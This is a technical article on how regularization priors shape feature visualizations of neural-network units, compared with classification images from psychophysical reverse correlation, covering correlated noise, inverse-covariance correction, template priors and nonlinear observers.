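# Regularization priors in feature visualization: what comes from the network and what from the analyst

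## Two ways of making a picture of what a system responds to

An artificial neural network that processes images turns a picture's pixel values into a long series of intermediate numbers, then turns those into an output such as a label. Each intermediate number measures how strongly some part of the network responds to the picture. To find out what a part responds to, researchers often compute a synthetic image that activates it strongly, a technique known as feature visualization. Without added assumptions about what images look like, the result usually resembles television static. Adding them produces legible pictures, but a patch of fur or an eye in the result may then come from the network, the assumptions, or both.

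Psychologists who study human vision had met a version of this problem some years earlier. In a method called reverse correlation, they show a person random noise, record the person's answers, and use both to compute a picture of what the person was looking for. Their choice of noise can affect that picture, and for simple observers the effect can be derived exactly. This makes reverse correlation a useful comparison for feature visualization.

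### Climbing to an image

Here, a unit is whatever part of the network someone wants to visualize. It may be a single neuron, a channel (one filter applied at every position of the image), a direction in a layer's activation space, or a feature found by a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. The unit's activation on an image x is a single number, s(x).

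The usual way to visualize a unit is activation maximization, which Erhan, Bengio and others introduced in 2009. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes the procedure, which starts from a random image. The computer calculates the gradient of the activation s, which gives, for each pixel, how much s would rise if that pixel's value increased slightly. It then moves all the pixels a small step in the direction of the gradient and repeats, often for hundreds or thousands of steps. The network's weights stay fixed. The process ends at a local peak, and a higher one may exist elsewhere.

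Nguyen and colleagues ran this on the "bell pepper" output unit of CaffeNet, an image classifier. The final image activates the unit strongly and the network classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine-grained noise.

The number of pixels partly explains the noise. A CaffeNet input of 227 by 227 pixels in three colours holds about 155,000 numbers, and changing each one very slightly can raise the activation a great deal if all the changes push it upward. Adversarial examples, images that a network misclassifies after changes too small for a person to notice, exploit the same sensitivity. The architecture also contributes. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) points to layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring ones, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, but adds that nobody fully understands why the noise forms. *Unlocking Feature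 Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel and colleagues, 2023) reports that the noise appears less often in networks that resist adversarial examples.

So the noise is partly a fact about the network, because the unit does respond to it. An analyst who suppresses the noise is choosing which of the unit's responses to show. Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, calls this suppression a "pre-interpretation", a step that somebody has to take before viewers can make sense of the picture just by looking at it.

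### The penalty as a prior

The standard remedy changes what the search maximizes:

s(x) − λR(x)

The regularizer, R(x), is larger for images the analyst considers less plausible, and λ sets how much activation the search must gain to offset an increase of 1 in R. In *SALVE* (2025), which visualizes sparse-autoencoder features, the penalties are the squared size of the pixel values and the total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. The static returns if λ is zero, while a very large λ makes the search produce the image that minimizes R, whichever unit is being visualized.

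The formula also has a reading in terms of probability. The image that maximizes s(x) − λR(x) also maximizes its exponential, which splits into two factors:

exp(s(x)) × exp(−λR(x))

Bayes' rule has the same form, since it makes the probability of an image given some evidence proportional to the probability of the evidence given the image, times the image's prior probability. If exp(s(x)) stands for the evidence term, then exp(−λR(x)) is the prior, up to a constant, and the finished picture is the most probable image under the two together. When R is the sum of the squared pixel values, the prior is a bell curve centered on a blank image, and each pixel has variance 1/(2λ), so doubling λ halves the variance. Nguyen and colleagues observe that leaving R out also amounts to a prior, under which all images, including static, are equally likely.

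The reading is exact only when s is the logarithm of a probability, as it can be for the outputs of a classifier. The raw activation of a neuron in a middle layer is not a log probability. Even for such a neuron, exp(−λR(x)) correctly ranks images by how much the analyst's formula favours them before any unit is considered, and this ranking is what matters for separating the unit's contribution from the analyst's assumptions.

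### Averaging noise

Reverse correlation instead adds random noise to the stimulus and records how the system responds. *Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation* (Ahumada, 2001) describes an early visual experiment of this kind on vernier acuity, the ability to see whether two lines are misaligned. On each trial the screen shows two horizontal lines end to end. The right-hand one is either level with the left or one pixel higher, and the computer adds an independent random value to every pixel. The observer answers "level" or "raised".

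On some trials the lines were level but the observer answered "raised", perhaps because the noise happened to look like a raised line. A single trial can't show this, so the computer saved the noise field from each trial, without the lines. It sorted the fields from one observer's 1,600 trials into four piles, one for each pairing of stimulus and answer. Ahumada averaged each pile, added the two averages for "raised" and subtracted the two for "level". The result, called a classification image, is bright where extra brightness made the observer more likely to answer "raised".

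The justification rests on a simple model in which the observer multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products, and answers "raised" if the total exceeds a criterion. The pattern of weights is the observer's template, w. Each noise field is the sum of a part that lies along w and a remainder. Only the part along w affects the total, so sorting trials by answer shifts the average of that part and leaves the average of the remainder at zero. Ahumada proves that the expected noise for each answer is therefore a multiple of w. If the observer sometimes answers differently to the same noise, this shrinks the multiple but does not change its pattern.

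The proof requires an observer that behaves like a template and white noise, in which pixels vary independently and by the same amount (and, in Ahumada's version, follow a normal distribution). If neighbouring pixels tend to vary together, the remainder affects the plain average, which becomes a blurred version of the template.

In the vernier task, an ideal observer would give weight only to pixels on the right, since the left line never moved. The classification image showed weight on both sides. Ahumada attributes this to the observer being unsure of the exact position and having to compare the two lines. Abbey says in SPIE's *Classification images aid understanding of visual task performance and diagnosis* that even a task as simple as finding a blob in noise takes at least 2,000 trials.

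The method can also be applied to systems other than people. Neuroscientists use it to map which parts of a scene a cell responds to, and *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) computes classification images for a network that classifies handwritten digits.

### Where the analyst's assumptions enter

Assumptions enter either method at three points: the stimuli or images it allows, the penalty, and any smoothing or selection the analyst applies afterwards. All three occur in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026), which applies activation maximization to a model that predicts human brain responses to video. The units were the average predicted responses of seven brain regions, including the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects. Bladon and Bent describe the method as a "prior-free probe",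 in contrast to work that uses image generators.

The method uses no generator, but it still relies on assumptions. The search covers only greyscale images built from a coarse 64-by-64 grid of spatial frequencies, which excludes fine detail. The objective penalizes the image's total energy, and the researchers set the penalty's strength at the smallest value that visibly suppressed unwanted texture. In the figure that compares the regions, they replaced one of the five face-area images with the clearest face the procedure had produced. They disclose all of this, but a reader who sees only the figure would overestimate how reliably the search produces a clear face.

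The analyst makes similar choices in reverse correlation. The choice of noise determines which stimuli the observer can respond to. Researchers can apply penalties when they fit a template statistically instead of averaging; *Classification images* (Murray, 2011) reviews techniques for this, including priors that reduce the number of weights to estimate. Researchers can also process the image afterwards. Ahumada prints the vernier result twice, once raw and once smoothed, with colour only where a weight differs significantly from zero. The smoothed version is much easier to read, and the reader can compare it with the raw one beside it to check what the smoothing did.

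The starting image can also introduce an assumption, because it affects which local maximum the search reaches. It belongs with the restrictions on the search, even though it doesn't appear in any formula.

### How much comes from the prior

Olah and colleagues write that with a learned prior "it may be unclear what came from the model being visualized". Asking how much came from the model and how much from the prior is meaningless without a specified comparison, which substitution provides.

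Keep the prior and everything else in the procedure, and replace the unit with another. Whatever would still be in the picture is the prior's contribution. Then do the reverse, keeping the unit and changing the prior: whatever survives has some claim to come from the unit. Suppose nine viewers in ten report a face in the picture of one unit, and eight in ten report a face in pictures of unrelated units made with the same generator. The unit then accounts for very little of that face, however striking it looks. (The numbers are invented, but any property that can be scored will do in place of faces.)

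Image restoration now has much the same test. In *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026), detail in a reconstructed photograph counts as supported by the evidence if it persists under plausible changes of prior and changes predictably with the measurement. *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* (2026), a study of decoding images from brain recordings, makes a nearly complete set of such comparisons. It searches for images that match a given set of features in three ways: with no image prior, with an untrained generator, and with a pretrained diffusion model, a type of image generator. It applies each method both to features predicted from the recordings and to features computed from the actual photograph.

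Bladon and Bent's experiment allows a small-scale test of changing the unit and changing the prior. Under identical settings, the face area yields eyes, noses and jaw outlines, while the region associated with places yields parallel lines, so the settings alone do not produce faces. When the researchers let the search use colour, the facial structure remained and a tinted, high-frequency texture appeared on top of it. The facial structure probably comes from the unit, because it disappears when the unit changes and stays when the prior changes, while the texture depends on what the search allows.

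Substitution can mislead in several ways. The same λ does not constrain every unit equally. If one unit's activation ranges up to 100 and another's up to 1, a fixed penalty has far more effect on the second. Units from one trained network may also share a response, say to fur, because the training images contained many dogs, and comparing them would wrongly attribute the fur to the prior. Using units from an untrained network avoids this problem. Conversely, two priors learned from similar photographs can produce the same detail, which would then be wrongly attributed to the unit. A prior may also affect some units more than others. For example, a generator that completes any hint of an eye into a whole face will do so only for units that respond to eye-like shapes, so the face comes from the unit and the prior together.

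### Sampling and climbing

The comparison between the two methods is limited because a psychophysicist averages stimuli drawn from a known distribution, while activation maximization moves away from typical images towards an extreme. Bladon and Bent found that their optimized images drove the predicted response of the face area to about 0.34, compared with 0.08 for a photograph of a face.

The results also differ in kind, because a classification image is a map of weights that the observer never saw, while a feature visualization is itself an input. For a unit that computes a weighted sum of its input, w·x, the two are the same apart from scale, because maximizing w·x − λ‖x‖² gives w/(2λ). Most units in a deep network don't compute a weighted sum of the input, so the optimized input need not resemble the classification image, which is an average over many inputs.

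More trials make a classification image more precise, by an amount the experimenter can calculate. In feature visualization, optimization runs from different random starts often produce similar images, as Nguyen and colleagues note, even when the unit also responds to quite different things. This similarity shows that the search is stable, but it doesn't help much in judging how much of the unit's behaviour the images cover.

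Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a method between the two. They reweight a model of natural images in proportion to exp(βs(x)), where β sets how strongly the unit's response s(x) affects the weighting, and then draw samples. If β is 1 and the image model is exp(−λR(x)), activation maximization looks for the single image with the highest density under this distribution. Sampling shows the distribution's spread, but the results still depend on the image model.

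### What the picture is evidence for

People use feature visualizations to support claims about what drives a unit most, what it responds to in ordinary images, and what the network uses it for. Activation maximization gives direct evidence only about what drives the unit most, and only among images the prior favours.

For ordinary images, an older alternative to synthesis is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at those with the highest activations. These are real images, and nobody has to write a regularizer. But the collection is itself a severe prior, since it gives every image outside it a probability of zero. It can also be unclear which part of a photograph causes the activation. If the top photographs show birds on branches, Nguyen and colleagues point out, the unit may respond to the bird or to the branch. Synthesis can sometimes separate the two.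 Photographs cover a wider range of responses, because an analyst can examine moderate activations as well as the highest, but the common practice of showing only the top nine loses this advantage.

Nguyen and colleagues used both synthetic images and an edited photograph to study a captioning network. They searched for images that would make the network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and the resulting images showed branches but no birds. This suggested that the network didn't need to see a bird to produce the caption, but the missing birds could also have been a quirk of their image generator. To test the hypothesis, they erased the bird from a photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network still captioned it as a bird.

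Finding out what the network uses a unit for requires changing the unit's activation and observing the output. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) does this for sparse-autoencoder features in a diffusion model by steering, which means artificially raising a feature's activation while the model generates an image. The paper compares the steered images with optimized images and dataset examples by eye, because there is no accepted measure. The search for each optimized image starts from an image made by steering the same feature, so some of the agreement between the two was there before the search began.

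## A linear template seen through white and correlated noise

A linear system multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds them up. Its template is a definite list of numbers, so we can calculate how far a picture of the template differs from it. Although such a system is a poor model of a deep network, and often of a person, it allows a direct comparison of two methods. Averaging noise and optimizing an image by gradient ascent distort its template in exactly the same way.

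The standard model in psychophysics, and the one behind Ahumada's proof, is the linear observer. With x for the stimulus, w for the template, c for the criterion and ε for internal noise, a random amount that changes from trial to trial even when the same stimulus returns, the rule is:

answer "yes" if w·x + ε > c

Doubling w, ε and c together leaves every answer unchanged, so an experiment can recover the pattern of the weights but not their absolute size. In a review of the method's first fifteen years, Murray counts the weighted sums derived from this model among the key developments.

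Ahumada's proof that averaging recovers the template assumed white noise. To see what happens without that assumption, let the stimuli be Gaussian with mean zero and covariance C, and split each one into two parts:

x = (w·x) × Cw/(w·Cw) + r

The first part is the best guess at the whole stimulus for someone who knows only the number w·x, and r is whatever the guess misses. The two are uncorrelated, which for Gaussian variables means independent. As in Ahumada's proof, sorting the trials by answer therefore shifts only the first part, which here points along Cw instead of w. With the criterion at zero and internal noise that is Gaussian with variance σ²:

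average x on "yes" trials = Cw × √(2/π) / √(w·Cw + σ²)

In white noise, C is a multiple of the identity matrix, so the average is proportional to the template w. In any other noise, the average is Cw. Each of its pixels is then a sum over all the weights, each multiplied by the covariance between its pixel and the one being computed. A pixel the observer ignores will still show up in the average if it tends to brighten along with one the observer uses.

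The scale factor explains why these experiments take so long. With white noise of variance 1, a template of length 1 spread over n pixels, and internal noise that contributes as much variability as the stimulus does, a typical weight is 1/√n. The difference between the "yes" and "no" averages at a typical pixel becomes as large as its random error after about πn trials. Mineault (2014), in *Parametric modelling of visual cortex at multiple scales*, gives the example of a modest moving stimulus, 16 by 16 pixels and 16 time steps, which has over 4,000 weights. For this stimulus the formula gives about 13,000 trials, and Mineault estimates that such an experiment may need tens of thousands from each observer.

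### The same matrix in a penalty

Now suppose the linear system is a unit in a network, with activation w·x, and an analyst visualizes it by activation maximization. The analyst uses a quadratic penalty built from the inverse of C, so the search maximizes

w·x − x·C⁻¹x/(2t)

where t sets how weak the penalty is. Read as a probability, this penalty is a Gaussian prior with covariance tC: images that would be rare as samples of that noise cost the most. At the peak the gradient is zero, so w − C⁻¹x/t = 0, and the finished picture is

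x* = tCw

Apart from contrast, this is the same picture the psychophysicist got by averaging over thousands of random stimuli, though here it came from optimization, without any sampling. A smoothness prior distorts the picture of a linear unit exactly as correlated noise distorts a classification image.

For a linear unit, weakening the penalty doesn't reduce the distortion, because t multiplies every pixel equally. The picture gains contrast but keeps the same wrong pattern, and with no penalty the activation has no maximum. Running the search for longer, or from new starting images, doesn't help either, since the objective has a single peak and every run ends there.

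The severity of the distortion depends on C. When the correlation between two pixels depends only on the offset between them, C multiplies each spatial frequency (each fineness of stripe) by the noise power at that frequency. Vision scientists often describe the power of natural scenes as falling as 1/f^β, where f is the frequency and β varies around 2 (Abbey and Eckstein, 2014, *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise*). An analyst might well take C from photographs to make the prior realistic. With β at 2, C would then weaken any part of a linear unit's template a hundred times more than a part ten times coarser.

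### Five pixels

A row of five pixels is enough to see this happen. Let each pixel have variance 1 and let the correlation between two pixels be 0.8 to the power of the distance between them: 0.8 for neighbours, 0.64 for pixels two apart, and so on. Written as a penalty, the same matrix gives

x·C⁻¹x = x₁² + [(x₂ − 0.8x₁)² + (x₃ − 0.8x₂)² + (x₄ − 0.8x₃)² + (x₅ − 0.8x₄)²] / 0.36

This is a familiar kind of smoothness penalty, which grows as a pixel's value moves away from 0.8 times its neighbour's.

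| What the unit computes | Weights w | Picture Cw |
|---|---|---|
| The middle pixel only | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.64, 0.8, 1, 0.8, 0.64) |
| The middle pixel against its neighbours | (0, −1, 2, −1, 0) | (−0.03, −0.04, 0.40, −0.04, −0.03) |
| The best test for a bright middle pixel in this noise | (0, −2.2, 4.6, −2.2, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) |

The unit that reads only the middle pixel appears as a broad hump. Its picture is more than half as bright at the ends of the row as in the middle, so an analyst would reasonably conclude that the unit adds up light over the whole row.

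The unit that compares the middle pixel with its neighbours is misread in the opposite way. Its negative flanks are half the size of the middle weight, but in the picture they are a tenth of the middle value, and the end pixels, which have no weight, look almost as dark as the flanks. The picture resembles a detector for a small bright spot. The comparison with the neighbours nearly disappears because the noise contains so little of the variation that would reveal it. The noise has about fifteen times as much variance along the uniform pattern (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) as along the alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1, 1).

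The last row of the table comes from the theory of the ideal observer, which performs a task as well as the noise permits. The ideal observer detects a known target s in Gaussian noise with the template C⁻¹s, as Abbey and Eckstein set out. If the target is a single bright pixel, this template subtracts the pixels on either side, because their noise helps predict the noise in the middle pixel. But the raw average multiplies the template by C, and CC⁻¹s is s. The same holds for any target in any Gaussian noise whose covariance has an inverse. An observer who has adapted perfectly to the correlations will therefore produce an uncorrected picture that is identical to the target and shows no sign of the adaptation.

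### Dividing the correlations out

Since the average is proportional to Cw, multiplying it by C⁻¹ recovers w. Abbey and Eckstein did this in an experiment where five people looked for a faint round blob in four textures, from white noise (β = 0) to very cloudy noise (β = 3). They multiplied each trial's noise field by the inverse covariance, sorted the results by stimulus and answer, and combined the averages with the same signs Ahumada used.

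White noise needs no correction, but there were good reasons to move beyond it. Natural scenes and X-ray images have correlated textures, and people used the available information least efficiently in white noise. They did better when Abbey and Eckstein filtered the white-noise images to give them an exponent of 2.

The corrected image is an unbiased estimate of the template if the observer is linear. Abbey and Eckstein call linearity a strong assumption, and the correction can fail for nonlinear systems.

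Even for a linear observer, the correction amplifies chance errors. Suppose that chance has raised the middle pixel of the raw five-pixel average by 0.05. The correction turns this error into 0.23 at the middle pixel and −0.11 on each side, so chance alone has produced a small copy of the middle-against-neighbours template. The variance of the error at an inner pixel is 4.6 times what it would be with white noise. If internal noise is the main source of variability in the answers, matching the precision of white noise takes 4.6 times as many trials.

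Steeper spectra make this much worse. At β = 3, a tenfold rise in frequency brings a thousandfold drop in power, so the correction has to multiply fine detail, and any random error in it, by a thousand relative to coarse detail. *Comparative observer effects in 2D and 3D localization tasks* notes this problem in its power-law condition, where the raw classification images are especially noisy, and addresses it by smoothing the images and limiting them to a spatial window. These steps assume that the template is smooth and compact. The smoothing brings back some of the blur that the correction removed, but the analyst now chooses how much and can report it.

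Another remedy is to keep the divisor from getting too close to zero. *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise* adds a constant to the noise power at every frequency before dividing by it. If the stimuli contain that much extra white noise, for example from rounding the pixel values, the sum is the true power and the correction stays exact. Otherwise the constant acts as a prior. The estimate keeps 91 per cent of the template's component at frequencies where the noise power is ten times the constant, but only 9 per cent where it is a tenth of the constant. The result is again a smoothed template, the same one that comes from penalizing the squared size of the weights during fitting. Mineault points out that with stimuli made from natural images, a penalty that looks neutral because it treats every weight alike ends up favouring low frequencies.

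Where the noise has no power, dividing by its power cannot recover the template. Suppose the second and fourth pixels are equal in every stimulus. An observer with weights (0, −1, 2, −1, 0) and another with weights (0, −2, 2, 0, 0) will then give the same answers, apart from internal noise, and no number of trials can distinguish them. Software commonly handles the resulting singular covariance matrix with the pseudo-inverse, which picks the solution with the smallest squared weights. Here it would report the symmetrical template for both observers. The symmetry would come entirely from the pseudo-inverse, and the output would not indicate this.

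Activation maximization has the same limitation whenever the analyst restricts the search, as Bladon and Bent did with their coarse grid of spatial frequencies. Images from such a search lack fine detail even if the unit responds to it, so they cannot show that the unit is insensitive to fine detail.

### Priors on the template

In the cases so far, C described the stimuli or the images. An experimenter can also leave the stimuli unchanged and put the assumptions into the estimate of the template. Instead of averaging, the experimenter fits a generalized linear model (GLM), which computes a weighted sum and then applies a fixed rule to turn the sum into the probability of a "yes". The estimate is the w that makes the recorded answers most probable.

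A GLM automatically accounts for correlations between pixels and doesn't require Gaussian noise. *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues* cites the second property as an advantage for work on speech, because the power of a sound at each time and frequency isn't normally distributed, even when the sound is ordinary noise. The model can also include influences unrelated to the template, such as Mineault's example of an observer's tendency to repeat the previous answer.

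The gain from the better statistical model alone depends on the observer's internal noise. Knoblauch and Maloney (2008), in *Estimating classification images with generalized linear and additive models*, compared a generalized linear model (GLM) with the conventional linear method on simulated observers. The GLM recovered the template more accurately when the observer had no internal noise, but its advantage shrank as the noise grew and eventually disappeared. This makes sense because a noiseless observer's answer shows with certainty which side of the criterion the stimulus fell on, and the GLM exploits that certainty. When the answers are erratic, each one is only weak evidence, and averaging them is close to the best way to use it.

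Knoblauch and Maloney then tried a generalized additive model, which assumes that the template is smooth and adapts the amount of smoothing to the data. Internal noise degraded its estimates less. For observers as inconsistent as people often are, most of the improvement therefore came from the smoothness assumption and little from the more accurate model of how an answer arises.

Analysts usually write the assumption as a penalty on the template. *A Psychophysical Imaging Method Evidencing Auditory Cue Extraction during Speech Perception* uses a quadratic penalty, the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring weights, and explains why something like it is necessary. Without a penalty, a model with thousands of weights fits chance patterns in the particular trials, so it matches the answers it was fitted to but fails to predict new ones.

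The objective now closely resembles that of activation maximization, with one term for the evidence and one for plausibility. But here the evidence term grows with every trial, while the plausibility term stays fixed. In white noise, a quadratic prior shrinks each component of the template to roughly N/(N + N₀) of its true size, where N is the number of trials and N₀ is larger the more the prior disfavours that component. Say N₀ is 100 for a coarse component and 2,000 for a fine one (invented figures). After 1,000 trials, the estimate contains 91 per cent of the coarse component and 33 per cent of the fine one. After 20,000 trials, it contains over 99 per cent and 91 per cent. With enough data, the prior stops mattering. Activation maximization has no equivalent of N, so for a linear unit the picture remains tCw however much computation the analyst uses.

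The experimenter can also use held-out data to set the strength of the penalty. In cross-validation, the procedure Mineault uses, the experimenter fits the template to most of the trials at several strengths and keeps the strength whose template best predicts the rest. Predictions are poor if the prior is so strong that it overrides the data, or so weak that the template fits noise in the responses. Predictive accuracy is a better basis for choosing the strength than how the template looks, but it only reveals errors that change the predictions. If the held-out trials use the same correlated noise, cross-validation will hardly distinguish two templates that differ only in fine detail, because they predict almost equally well.

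Assuming that a template is smooth reduces the number of trials needed but introduces bias, and whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the template. If we replace every weight in a white-noise estimate with the average of itself and its two neighbours, the variance of the random error falls to a third, as if the experimenter had run three times as many trials. For a template like (0, 1, 1, 1, 0), the result is (0.33, 0.67, 1, 0.67, 0.33), which is a bit broad but recognizable. For the template (0, −1, 2, −1, 0), it is (−0.33, 0.33, 0, 0.33, −0.33), so the middle weight has vanished and the flanks have changed sign. If the width of the smoothing stays fixed, more trials will reduce the random error but not this bias.

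Mineault, in work with Simon Barthelmé and Christopher Pack, uses a prior that allows some sharp structure while still reducing the number of unknowns. It describes the template as a sum of smooth building blocks, such as Gaussian blobs, and assumes that only a few have nonzero weights. The penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Unlike a squared penalty, which barely affects small weights, it pushes small weights toward zero as strongly as large ones, so a block that improves the fit only marginally gets a weight of exactly zero. Among penalties that raise the absolute weight to some power, this one yields the fewest active blocks without creating local optima that aren't global.

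In simulations, the sparse prior gave less noisy and more accurate classification images than earlier methods, and from fewer trials. The simulated templates were a Gabor pattern (stripes that fade out at the edges) and a difference of two Gaussians. A few smooth blobs describe both of these well, so the simulations tested the prior only in cases that suit it. Mineault also applied the method to a human observer, whose true template nobody knows.

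One reason to expect sparse templates is that cells early in the visual system seem suited to sparse descriptions of images. Another is an informal survey in which published classification images mostly looked like a few lines and blobs. The survey is weaker evidence than it appears, because at least three of its publications are also on Mineault's list of studies for which smoothing and thresholding had proven useful. Smoothing and thresholding noisy data tends to leave a few blobs whatever the observer was doing, so some of the regularity used to justify the new prior may come from the priors in those earlier analyses.

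### Noise tailored to the task

The remaining way to save trials is to change the stimuli. If n independent pixels require about πn trials, white noise with 4,096 pixels requires about 13,000. Noise that varies in only 400 independent ways should require around 1,300, but the experimenter has to guess which 400 matter.

Duwell, Gurariy and Greenberg (2024), in *Optimal Noise Choice for Reverse Correlation Experiments Depends on the Base Image*, simulated an observer who judged the tilt of striped Gabor patches under white noise, noise made of sinusoids and noise made of Gaussian blobs. They varied the fineness of the stripes and ran between 1,000 and 10,000 trials. No type of noise was best in every condition. The most efficient type seemed to be the one whose features most resembled the base image, the picture that the noise covers.

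Duwell and colleagues measured quality partly by how well the classification image correlated with the base image, and the Cw result is a reason to distrust that measure. In the extreme case, every noise field is the base image multiplied by a random number. The covariance then has only one direction, so the average is a copy of the base image for any template that responds to the base image at all. The correlation would be perfect after a handful of trials, but the experiment would have revealed nothing about the template's pattern. Noise that merely resembles the base image produces a milder form of this bias. Duwell and colleagues also compared each result with a reference classification image from 20,000 trials, which is a fairer test as long as the reference doesn't share the bias of the noise under test.

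Duwell and Greenberg (2025) automated the choice of noise in a follow-up, *Psychophysical Reverse Correlation Experiments are Accelerated via Novel Tailored Noise Generation*. Their algorithm samples the base images through windows of various sizes and combines the samples into noise with nearly the same spatial-frequency spectrum as those images. They tested it on three simulated tasks: telling left from right tilt with coarse stripes, telling left from right tilt with fine stripes, and telling smiling faces from neutral ones. They ran every task with white noise and with the noise tailored to each of the three tasks, repeating each combination 50 times. This time they scored the results by their structural similarity to a veridical classification image. In all three tasks, the noise tailored to that task did best and gave interpretable images within 1,000 trials, compared with the 5,000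 to 10,000 they say are usually needed.

They also found that the frequencies in the noise influenced which features stood out in the images, and they warn that the noise can filter what a classification image shows. For a linear observer, this filter is C. Dividing by C would restore the balance at every frequency where the noise has power, but it would also bring back the random error at the weak frequencies, and with it much of the need for more trials.

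A prior in the estimator is easier to revise than one in the stimuli. If a smooth template looks suspicious, the experimenter can refit the same trials with a different penalty, but refitting cannot recover a feature that the stimuli never contained. Suppose a person told smiling faces from neutral ones partly by a fine texture around the eyes, and the tailored noise had no power at that scale. After 1,000 trials, the classification image would be clear, but the texture would be missing from it.

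## Nonlinear observers, neurons and networks probed with different stimuli

When a system is linear, correlated stimuli distort the estimate of its template by a known matrix, C, and multiplying by the inverse of C corrects the distortion. A nonlinear system may have no single template. Its response to a change in one pixel can depend on the values of other pixels, so an estimate that describes the system well for one set of stimuli may describe it badly for another.

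With Gaussian stimuli we can say exactly what the corrected estimate measures. Let s(x) be the system's average response to a stimulus x, and ∇s(x) its gradient there. An identity known as Stein's lemma gives

C⁻¹ × (covariance of x with s(x)) = average of ∇s(x) over the stimuli

The left side is the corrected classification image, up to scale. The right side contains the gradient that activation maximization follows from one image to the next. Reverse correlation averages this gradient over a cloud of stimuli. In a linear system the gradient is w everywhere, so the average doesn't depend on the cloud's position.

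A unit that outputs the larger of two pixel values has gradient (1, 0) when the first pixel is brighter and (0, 1) when the second is. If each pixel is brighter half the time, the estimate is (0.5, 0.5). If the first pixel is nearly always brighter, the estimate is close to (1, 0), and an analyst would conclude that the unit ignores the second pixel. More trials would not change either estimate, because each is correct for the stimuli used.

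A linear-nonlinear (LN) model, a common kind of nonlinear system, computes a weighted sum w·x and passes it through a fixed curve, such as a threshold. Its gradient is always a multiple of w, so any Gaussian cloud still yields the right pattern of weights, unless the curve is symmetrical and the slopes on its two sides cancel. The observer in Ahumada's proof is an LN model.

### Weight on a pixel that does nothing

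If a system's response does not depend on a pixel, its gradient for that pixel is zero. With Gaussian stimuli the corrected estimate is also zero, but with photographs, which are not Gaussian, it may not be.

Suppose a unit outputs the value of one pixel when that value is positive and 0 otherwise. The pixel is dark (−1), grey (0) or bright (1), equally often. A second pixel, which the unit ignores, is 1 whenever the first is dark or bright. Similarly, in photographs, strong contrast in one place tends to go with strong contrast nearby, whatever its sign.

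| First pixel | Second pixel | Unit's response | Half of first plus half of second |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The best linear fit gives the ignored pixel as much weight as the pixel that drives the unit. Correcting for correlations doesn't help, because the two pixels are uncorrelated. Held-out stimuli of the same kind would not reveal the mistake either, because the fit predicts every response perfectly. If we draw the second pixel independently of the first on a fifth of the trials, the weights become 0.5 and 0.4. A model that includes the cutoff at zero would then recover the correct weights, but the linear fit still would not.

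Lesica, Ishii and colleagues (2008) demonstrated a related bias with a simulated neuron in *Estimating Receptive Fields from Responses to Natural Stimuli with Asymmetric Intensity Distributions*. The neuron weights the two most recent brightness values by 0.3 and −0.15, adds them, and responds only if the sum is positive. Averaging recovered these weights from white Gaussian noise, and also from correlated Gaussian noise after the usual correction for correlations. They then drew each value independently from an exponential distribution, in which most values lie a little below the mean and a few lie far above it. The estimate was wrong, and the correction had no effect because there were no correlations to remove. For an exponential distribution shifted to have mean zero, the average can be calculated exactly, and its second weight is −0.18 times the first instead of −0.5 times.

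Meyer, Williamson and colleagues (2017) give a geometric reason in *Models of Neuronal Stimulus-Response Functions*. All stimuli with the same value of w·x lie on a hyperplane perpendicular to w, and an LN neuron responds to them all alike. If the stimuli on each hyperplane are spread evenly around the point where it crosses the line along w, their average falls on that line. A lopsided spread pulls the average to one side. In their two-dimensional simulation, the average of the stimuli that made the neuron fire pointed along the true filter when the stimuli were Gaussian, but not when one dimension followed a uniform distribution.

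Lesica and colleagues remove the bias by giving less weight to stimuli that are common among those of the same overall size. With this correction they recovered the true weights, even from a recorded sequence of natural brightness values that was correlated and lopsided. But the method requires an estimate of how probable each stimulus is, and they expect it to work less well as the number of dimensions grows. For an image with thousands of pixels, the experimenter would almost never see two stimuli similar enough to estimate a probability directly.

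### Fitting the curve as well as the template

Instead of reweighting the stimuli, an experimenter can fit a model that includes the nonlinearity. A method called maximally informative dimensions starts with a candidate template k and computes k·x for every stimulus. It compares the distribution of these values over all stimuli with their distribution over the stimuli that produced a spike, the electrical pulse with which a neuron responds. The best template is the one for which the two distributions differ most, as measured by

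I(k) = Σ p(k·x | spike) × log[ p(k·x | spike) / p(k·x) ]

If the neuron's response depends on the stimulus only through w·x, no other template can score higher than w. This argument does not require symmetrical stimuli, and the method still found the true filter in the simulation with the uniform dimension. In practice, the search can stop at a local maximum.

Logistic regression is a generalized linear model with an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Its objective has a single peak, but the weights may be biased if the real curve has a different shape. *Discriminative Learning of Receptive Fields from Responses to Non-Gaussian Stimulus Ensembles* (Meyer, Diepenbrock and colleagues, 2014) therefore treats the problem as classification. Its method looks for the boundary that best separates stimuli that produced a spike from those that didn't, and uses the direction perpendicular to that boundary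 as the template. With natural stimuli, this method was less sensitive to the shape of the curve than a generalized linear model. Because spikes are rare, it has to weight errors on spikes more heavily than errors on silences. Without this weighting, the template in one simulation pointed in the wrong direction.

The assumed distribution of the responses also matters. Meyer, Williamson and colleagues simulated a neuron that could fire at most once in each time step and fitted two models to its responses to 5,000 stimuli. One model correctly treated each response as either a spike or no spike. The other assumed a Poisson distribution, which allows any number of spikes per step. Both recovered the neuron's filter when it fired on 20 per cent of the steps, but the Poisson model failed when it fired on 80 per cent. This is because the Poisson model neglects the steps without a spike, which are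 the informative ones when a neuron fires most of the time.

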